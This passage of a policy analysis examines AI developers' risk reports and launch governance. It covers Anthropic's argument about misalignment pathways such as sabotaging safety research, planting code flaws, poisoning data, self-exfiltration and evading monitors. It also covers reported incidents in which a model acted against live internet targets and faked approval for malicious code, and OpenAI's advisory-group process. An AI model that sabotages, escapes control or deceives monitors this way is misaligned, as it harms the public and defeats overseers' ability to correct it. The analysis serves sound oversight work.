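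The policy does not set a maximum level of risk, so Anthropic could meet every requirement, conclude that the risk is high and still proceed. GovAI sees one advantage in this. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. But GovAI doubts that an admission of unacceptable risk in a report would attract as much attention as a pause would have.

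### The August argument about misalignment

The August 2026 Risk Report has the most formal argument so far. In it, Anthropic calls a particular computation inside a model "misaligned" if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model. Reasoning can therefore be misaligned even when the answer looks harmless.

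Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could put less than full effort into safety research or undermine particular projects. It could plant flaws in code, or poison training data, to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

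The argument then splits misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

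The sum of the three results is the risk from accidental misalignment acting through the eight pathways. The factors come from Claims 2 to 6.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High; Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
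| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 2 is that the misbehaviour seen so far, though concerning, mostly comes from models trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic supports Claim 3 by noting that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and that when researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic also thinks its alignment tests give such behaviour many chances to appear. It supports Claim 4 with similar evidence but less confidence, and adds that a current model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

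Claim 5 is a chain of four steps: a model intent on harm would probably make more than one attempt, some attempts would be monitored, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. For Claim 6, Anthropic says only that protections are "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment that its tests had missed.

Two more claims address risks that the sum doesn't include. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is adequate. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk, because it would be hard to hide and few people would have a motive.

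The following example uses invented numbers, none of them from Anthropic, to show how the parts fit together. Harm is measured in points, and a full catastrophe counts as 1,000.

| Kind (invented numbers) | Probability | Harm | Share left | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 100 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 10 | 20% | 0.2 |
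| Total | | | | 0.8 |

In this example, the least likely kind contributes the most risk. Halving the harm from known misbehaviour, which staff can observe, would reduce the total by only about 6%.

### If models can hide what they do

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Most of the sum depends on this claim, though it doesn't appear in the sum. The evidence comes from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing the right moment to act.

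Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claims 3 and 4 would lose much of their support, because the absence of warning signs in earlier models is reassuring only if the signs would have been visible. Claim 5 would fail at its third step, which requires monitors to catch an attempt, and Claim 6 would have almost no support. Claim 2 would still hold for the misbehaviour already seen, but Anthropic could no longer assume that it had seen the worst. Some protections would still work, such as barriers that deny a model access whether or not anyone detects its intentions.

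The invented numbers can show how much the total would change if Claim 1 were false. Suppose that pervasive misalignment is then 10% likely and 90% of its harm gets through. Context-dependent misalignment is 30% likely and 80% of its harm gets through. For known misalignment, the share that gets through doubles to 40%. The three results are then 9, 2.4 and 0.2, for a total of 11.6, more than 14 times the original 0.8. If there were a one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 was false, the expected total would be about 1.9, and over 60% of it would come from the case where the claim is false. An author with limited time should therefore probably test Claim 1 before refining any single factor.

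Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but considers the evidence weak, because it comes from evaluations and a model good at concealment might also recognise when it is being evaluated. Anthropic says in the report that it shares some of this concern.

Anthropic has described how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This doesn't prove that its written reasoning was misleading, but if it was, a monitor that relied on that reasoning would have misjudged what the model knew.

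### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The main cause was an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards and gave it internet access. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious one, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it.

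These events happened after the report's coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic could have left them for the next report. It included them even though it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

The caution was sensible, but it means readers can't derive the published rating from the published argument. Mowshowitz points out a simpler reason for the higher rating. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. "Very low" could describe at most the risk from accidental misalignment that works through the eight pathways. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

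| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

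The table gives the February ratings as first published, before Anthropic revised the rating for known weapons because of the missing contractor filters. rud.is lists the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", but the summary table in the February report lists it as "very low".

### Does the argument cover enough?

The list of eight pathways is the easiest part to attack. Mowshowitz argues that dealing with eight foreseen dangers shows little about unforeseen ones, because staff designed the protections with those eight in mind. The pathways would be better evidence if nobody had prepared for them, as with a held-out test set. His example is the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face incident. Much of the harm there was a side effect, including damage to the training process, while Anthropic's pathways mostly involve a model deliberately undermining something.

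Anthropic's rating change supports him. Offensive hacking is not one of the four threats in the Risk Report, yet hacking incidents were the biggest reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating.

Anthropic can partly answer this because the evidence for Claim 1 isn't tied to any one pathway. A model that can't hide its reasoning should also be easier to catch when it does something outside the listed pathways. In April, Anthropic claimed only that its pathways were "sufficiently representative". But this answer is weaker under the August definitions, where misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to a priority pathway. Claims 3 and 4 are about severe misalignment, so they are limited to the same list of pathways.

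Mowshowitz also calls the decomposition an accounting identity. Any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or dependent on context, so the parts must add up to the whole whatever the facts are. Nobody knows how to measure most of the factors, and words such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied. The split still helps critics see which judgment to dispute. It also makes it easier to see that Anthropic is least confident about its protections in the case where it most needs them. But a formula can make rough judgments look like a calculation. It also encourages readers to treat the factors as independent when a single mistake can make several of them worse at once, as in the example with invented numbers.

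The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment raises another problem, because the context that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that it is no longer being tested, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a model would behave well in every evaluation and badly in many real situations. Anthropic partly allows for this by being less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3, but a report should treat this kind of trigger separately from rare and accidental ones.

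Some of the reassurance also depends on future action. Anthropic writes that mitigating flaws planted in code should be possible and that it would invest the resources if required. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to commit to specifics about when that investment would be required and what it would then do. Such a commitment would also make the next report easier to judge.

### Automated research after the tests ran out

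The second threat Anthropic considers is that AI could speed up research, especially AI research, faster than society can adapt. In February, it argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were already saturated, and the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out.

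By August, Anthropic rated the risk "low" and was less sure of its rating. According to Axios, the company explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

One replacement is CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers Preview's score and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it. Comparing Model 2 with Mythos 5 is probably fairer. There was less evidence for other fields, and the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

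The threshold is also difficult to measure. Anthropic's policy counts it as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Version 3.4 clarifies that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. The policy's reason is that other factors might keep holding progress back.

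Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It most fears a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in one year. Its November determination that it had met the threshold shows that a rating made with saturated tests can need revising within three months. It does not show that August's "low" rating was wrong, because the determination relied partly on models Anthropic expected to build.

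### The reworded threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its policy page. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. It must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier.

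Anthropic's policy describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, the team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. Without it, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training, still uses the phrase "significantly help".

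There is a good case that this is a clarification. Almost any capable model helps an expert team a little, by summarising papers or fixing code, and nobody can say exactly when that help becomes significant. The new version specifies the people, the task and the obstacle, so testers have something more definite to examine.

The case that Anthropic moved the threshold is also strong. A model that lets an expert team finish in one year instead of five, but can't replace the specialist, helps significantly without crossing the new threshold. This difference soon mattered for Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the reworded threshold in June. Anthropic also believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which on its face would have met the old wording. Mowshowitz considers replacing specialists a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic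 now considers only that one. He also thinks developers should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule shortly before a decision that depends on it.

Another part of the threshold became stricter, so a model could now cross it by enabling a smaller catastrophe than before. The February Risk Report described weapons causing damage "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the current policy covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

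The new wording is clearer, but it also changes the threshold, making it harder to reach in the respect that mattered for Mythos 5. The practical effect was limited because Anthropic applied strict biology filters anyway. Anthropic should still have included the verdict under the old wording in its report on the first model judged under the new one.

Anthropic did give rough numbers for this threat. It put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten such actors. The estimate seems to cover the whole threat, not just the part that Anthropic's models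 add.

He thinks even the top of the range is too low. The figure for use seems far too low to him, especially for accidental release, and the figure for attempts seems low given the historical record of large states. He also suggests that the factors depend on each other, since a state that expects to succeed is more likely to try. A model that raises the chance of success could therefore also raise the number of attempts. Because Anthropic published the numbers, he could identify which ones he disputes, which is much harder with a rating of "low".

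### Marginal risk and the case for going ahead

A developer can admit that the risk is high and still argue for a launch by claiming that other companies would create nearly the same risk without it. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it has to compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

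The argument is sometimes sound. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's refusal to offer it may protect nobody. But if five companies sell models that would help an attacker equally well, an attacker turned away by one can go to another. Each company can then truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, although together they create the entire risk. For this reason, the policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic examined absolute risk by asking how high the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

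Marginal analysis suits some threats better than others. An attacker may be able to switch to another company's chatbot, but if a misaligned Claude model corrupts Anthropic's safety research, the existence of a competitor's model does not mean that harm would have happened anyway.

The comparison also assumes that Anthropic's choices don't affect the risk from other companies, and the August report gives reasons to doubt this. Competitors train their models on Claude's outputs, Anthropic's research findings spread, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. Some of the risk that Anthropic would attribute to others therefore exists partly because of Anthropic, and a fair analysis would count that share as Anthropic's.

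The last step is to weigh risk against benefit. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the company could do useful things. In August, it reached the same conclusion and listed benefits such as delaying the general release of its strongest cyber-capable model, supporting some safety laws and publishing information about its own failures. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for these but notes that the company can't be objective about whether it should exist.

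The benefits and risks also aren't measured in a common unit. A reader can't tell how much extra risk Anthropic would accept in return for more influence over legislation, for example, or whether a rating of "medium" would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic could make the weighing testable by stating in advance what rating for which threat would lead it to stop.

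## Who reads the reports inside the company and what they decide

A written risk argument can change a launch only if the people making the decision read it in time and are willing to act on it. At OpenAI, a committee reads the reports and advises the chief executive. At Anthropic, staff criticise a draft of the Risk Report, and then the chief executive and one other officer approve it.

### OpenAI's advisory group

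OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate ("OpenAI Leadership") appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the members don't have to agree.

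The group reads the capability report first. The framework lists three possible responses:

- The group finds that the model has crossed a threshold and recommends putting the matching safeguards in place and assessing them, unless staff have already done so.
- It finds that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommends no further action.
- It asks for a deep dive because it needs more evidence.

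The framework describes the second response for models that stayed below the indicative thresholds on the automated tests. The group may still use its judgment about a model that scored above a threshold, but it would need a reason to set the score aside, such as a flaw in the test. Authors who know of such a reason should state it next to the score.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then reviews the safeguards report. The group considers the model's capability, the harms in the threat model, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. It can then recommend deployment or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it may recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the launch.

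The group therefore has options besides launching or not launching, and a good safeguards report covers some of them. If the authors have assessed only a full public release, the group has no evidence about a narrower one, such as a release to vetted customers with monitoring on every account.

OpenAI writes that the group will "strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a company with products to ship, but it could matter in a close case, where another month of testing is usually the most disruptive request the group could make.

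Leadership makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts whatever risk remains. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group taking part. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so a slow or divided committee can't hold up a launch. Making one person clearly responsible has some merit, but it lets the chief executive decide how much the group's advice counts, unless the board steps in.

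The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. It can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require any director to read a capability or safeguards report before a launch. If the committee doesn't ask for one, its first chance to object may come after the model is public.

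OpenAI also has a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly. The group then processes the report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

### Anthropic's two approvers

At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback as well. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's development and deployment plans.

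Once the executives have approved the report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it, so this is a weak check on timing. It is a better check on candour, because directors and trustees can see objections that the executives read and rejected. OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to collect staff criticism of a report or pass it to the board.

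The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible breaches. These duties can conflict, and Anthropic has addressed part of the problem. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on complaints. However, these rules only cover breaches of the policy, and an officer who accepts a weak argument in good faith hasn't committed one.

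The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when a marginal risk analysis, which compares the model with competitors' models, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The extra approval makes sense because this is the easiest argument for a company under competitive pressure to believe, and it gets easier to believe as competitors' safety gets worse.

The word "major" is the weak point, because somebody has to judge how large a role the argument played, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. One of the two people whose approval would normally be enough can therefore influence whether anyone else has to approve. An author can make this judgment harder to distort by stating in the report whether the conclusion would be the same if no competitor existed.

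OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. It doesn't need the board's approval. Anthropic's rule for the same argument requires more people to agree, which could stop a bad decision before it takes effect, though OpenAI's fixed conditions would be easier for an outsider to check.

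### What other employees may read

Most of a company's experts neither write nor approve its reports, and some of them will know things that the writers and approvers have missed. Anthropic must share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Everyone with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

Until July 2026, Anthropic required the unredacted report to go to all staff with regular clearance. It said it changed this because some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grows. That is a fair reason, but the new minimum is fixed at 200 people, so it will cover a smaller share of staff as the company grows. The policy also doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses them. They would be a much better check if they included people who run the systems the report describes but didn't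 help write it.

OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, though OpenAI limits this for highly sensitive information. An employee therefore has to know that a report exists before asking about it, and a summary is a poor basis for finding a technical mistake. But because the summary includes the recommendation, someone who reads it and then sees the launch can tell whether leadership followed the advice. OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report suspected breaches of their policies, and Anthropic's policy also says that staff may do so anonymously.

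Wide access does not guarantee that anyone spots an error. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report came out under the older, more generous access rule, while the biological filters on its contractor platforms were off, and they stayed off until April. The report didn't cover those platforms, and readers were probably looking for mistakes in what it did cover.

### Astra, from the finding to the release

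The Astra launch is the best public example of a capability finding that changed what a developer did. OpenAI published enough dates to reconstruct most of the timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Announced this and said it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
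| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and found its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra and published the system card |
| 9 September | Revised the system card's section on alignment |

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August didn't mention a finished Capabilities Report, so the evidence may well have changed the plan before anyone had finished writing it. "Cannot rule out" isn't one of the three responses listed in the framework. While it gathered more evidence, OpenAI acted as if the threshold might have been crossed, which fits its commitment in the framework to start work on safeguards before a formal finding.

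Besides the pause, OpenAI responded to the finding immediately by extending monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. The monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. According to the system card, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and a period of restricted deployment before more staff could use Astra models as coding agents. Work stayed paused until it complied with the new requirements.

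Some of the delay came from the Hugging Face incident rather than the finding. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident to secure its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI has said it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It hasn't said how much of that delay the incident would have caused anyway.

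The record shows more clearly how the safeguards report was used. According to the system card, which includes a public summary of the report, the internal version informed both the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at launch. The advisory group can recommend this kind of condition, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the group suggested this one.

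OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and publicly called Astra Critical four days later. A Critical finding would have required it to halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. Readers can't tell whether the advisory group had already judged Astra Critical by 28 August, or whether it had any say in the restart.

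### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI keeps an internal record of the reports sent to the advisory group and of the group's decision and reasoning. It has promised to publish its own reasoning for major launches, but not the group's recommendations, so leadership could overrule the group without anyone outside the company knowing.

Even the Astra system card leaves unclear what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether leadership agreed. According to the card, the safeguards report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This most naturally means that the group recommended the launch, but it would also be true if the group had asked for another two weeks and leadership had refused, though nothing suggests that this happened. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence on what the group recommended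 and whether leadership followed the recommendation in full.

Outsiders also can't see whether anyone in the group disagreed. Its members had conflicting evidence to argue about. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it find serious new flaws but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A careful member could have argued from this evidence that Astra was still High. Another could have argued that a Critical model shouldn't launch while OpenAI was still testing its fixes for newly found jailbreaks. To its credit, OpenAI published Irregular's result and disclosed that testing was continuing, but it didn't publish how the group weighed them.

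The missing record matters more for the next launch than for this one. If two members thought the safeguards were barely good enough, the people writing the next report should know which part worried them. A short statement of the main disagreement, without names, would preserve this. It would also make it easier for members to disagree, because their objections would be recorded even if they were outvoted or overruled by the chair.

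Outsiders also don't know how long the group had the reports, who acted as leadership, or whether the board's committee looked at the case before 3 September. At Anthropic, they don't see the internal feedback that goes to the board and the Trust. They may see that a Risk Report openly discusses its weaknesses without knowing whether staff had to fight to include them.

### Short reviews and late reports

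The right to ask for more tests is of little use when the launch is only days away. SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI on a Friday, and the company released the model the following Tuesday. OpenAI already had the preliminary findings, so the final report may have contained few surprises. But OpenAI would have had at most two working days to understand any new finding, test it and change the plan.

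The first Astra launch had a similar problem in an important area. OpenAI was relying partly on monitors to catch a misaligned model. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade those monitors, but it didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it knew less about what would happen in practice. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. An advisory group in this position has to choose between waiting and deciding without the most relevant test. The report can at least make this choice visible by listing each unfinished test, what result would change the recommendation, and how many days the test would take.

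David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay published on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next without enough time to work carefully, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blames the culture more than a missing rule, and he called that culture "broken" on American public radio, as reported by Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

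This is one person's view, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample. But Robinson knew the work firsthand, and his complaint fits the framework's design. The advisory group has all the formal options it needs. Whether it uses them depends on how its members expect colleagues to react when they ask for more time, which written procedures can't determine.

When a review is rushed, staff can easily end up finishing the report after the company has in effect made its decision. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient before it had finished a new wave of red-teaming. By the launch, its searches for new attacks had found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which it then worked to block. After a public announcement, it would have taken more courage to act on any disappointing results from the remaining tests.

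On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI also expanded the system card's account of the limits of its alignment tests. It added, for example, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The internal report may already have included this caveat. If it didn't, the advisory group based its decision on a more confident account than the one OpenAI now gives.

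Anthropic's rules allow some late reporting, because a Risk Report may review the internal use of a strong model months after that use began. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions based on risk assessments, so someone does consider the risks beforehand. But the staff feedback and the notice to the board come with the Risk Report, and by then it would be awkward to conclude that the company shouldn't have started using the model.

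Anyone judging one of these reports should ask when its authors finished it, when the reviewers gave their verdict and when the company committed to the launch. If the commitment came first, the report is a record of the decision and probably had little influence on it.

### Whom the authors answer to

Employees write the risk reports, and some of their managers want the model to launch. This doesn't make the reports dishonest, but an author who writes "we can't rule this out" may create months of work for colleagues, and may need approval from someone responsible for the schedule.

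In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described the replacement as an executive in charge of both teams. Such an executive can get researchers to fix a problem quickly, but would also have to choose between a research deadline and a safety objection. Previously, two people of similar rank might have argued the matter before the chief executive.

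In August, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. According to the report, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial on 18 August.

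The two accounts are closer than they sound. The Next Web notes that nobody disputes that senior staff divide responsibility by subject. OpenAI disputes only that the team has ceased to exist. A different specialist is therefore probably in charge of the evidence for the reports in each area. Specialists who work near the engineers will know the model better, and engineers may find it harder to ignore them.

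It may be unclear who should write about a problem that spans several subjects. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong cybersecurity abilities and enough autonomy could escape the company's technical controls and undermine its ability to track every other risk. The biology lead might then rely on a monitor that the cybersecurity lead knows the model can defeat. Someone has to read all the sections together and have the authority to change them. By OpenAI's description, that person should be Jain, but the statement didn't specify whether Jain also has the combined research and safety role or works under the person who does.

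Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. OpenAI reached its finding on Astra about a week after the reported reorganisation, and the bad news reached the company's leaders overnight. But the signs in that case were unusually strong, and the company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. A doubtful result at a time of less scrutiny would be a harder test of whether authors can still slow a launch.

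## Making the public version

The public usually reads a different document from the one decision-makers read. Internal reports can contain jailbreaks that still work, details of partners' systems and unfinished analyses. Before publication, staff either remove this material or write a new document without it.

OpenAI mostly writes a new document for the public. It has only promised to publish information about its results and reasoning, though some press accounts wrongly reported that it would publish the Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports themselves. Anthropic publishes an edited copy of its Risk Report. If the editor marks the cuts, readers can see where material is missing, which they can't do with a newly written document.

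### From the internal reports to the Astra system card

The table compares what OpenAI's framework expects internally with what the company published about GPT-6 Astra.

| Internal material | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|
| Scores from the automated tests | Scores, indicative thresholds and the correction for refusals |
| Observations that change how to read the scores | Notes on tests that were close to saturation or had other faults |
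| The case that the safeguards are enough | A public summary of the safeguards report |
| Evidence that the safeguards work | Results of jailbreak, alignment and monitoring tests |
| Known limits | Some at launch, and more in a revision six days later |
| The advisory group's recommendation and reasoning | Only that the safeguards report informed the recommendation |

OpenAI published enough evidence for an outsider to rework much of the biology assessment, but almost nothing about the deliberation.

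The card also includes many results that have little to do with the launch decision under the framework, such as how Astra handles conversations about self-harm, requests from teenagers, harmful images and instructions hidden in web pages. These tests are worthwhile, but including them makes it harder to see which results could have stopped the launch. The seven-point overview at the front helps. Its first point is that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and its fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Including the monitoring problem in the overview suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide it.

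OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect Astra in use. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. This helps show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the ones it trained on. In a second test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and OpenAI measured how often Astra withstood all of a given number of attempts. This shows how much persistence helps an attacker.

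### Summaries of the public version

Anthropic also publishes plain-language summaries of its system cards. They are convenient, but each round of shortening removes information. For example, *Anthropic's Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful task while doing an assigned job. The model almost never succeeded when a monitor could read its reasoning. When its reasoning was hidden, it succeeded less often than Claude Opus 5.5, but the summary gives no figure for either model.

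The summary for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, does give success rates of 6% for Haiku and 49% for Opus 5.5 on one test with hidden reasoning. Someone who read only the Sonnet summary would not know that "less often than Opus" could mean 40% of the time.

Public documents also rely on conclusions from other documents. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher thresholds for weapons and automated research because the generally more capable Opus 5.5 was below them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk as "low" and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants to check the Fable rating has to consult a report from which Anthropic removed a relevant incident.

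### What Anthropic cuts and what it must disclose

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, which argued that the protections on Claude Opus 4 were good enough, came with a short note about what the public version left out. According to the note, the internal version had more detail on company secrets, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement".

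The first two are easy to defend, but the third is more doubtful because the executives may have relied on those analyses when they made their decision. Leaving them out can make the evidence look more settled than it was. A company might worry that people will keep quoting early figures long after they're corrected, but labelling the results preliminary would often be enough. Anthropic did this when it published one unfinished analysis, the small trial in which novices planned how to acquire a virus.

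The note also didn't show where the cuts were. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was a little better. Its contents list has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between the appendices on protection levels and on the security of model weights. Readers can tell that a whole appendix is missing, but not its subject or length. METR, which reviewed the section on automated research, saw five passages that the public version lacks. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this private evidence, which is good practice for anyone who has seen more than their readers have.

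In April 2026, Anthropic explained more carefully why it had cut text from its report on Claude Mythos Preview. It said it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Under the second criterion, a trade secret could stay in the report if publishing it would benefit the public enough.

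Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July, lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report:

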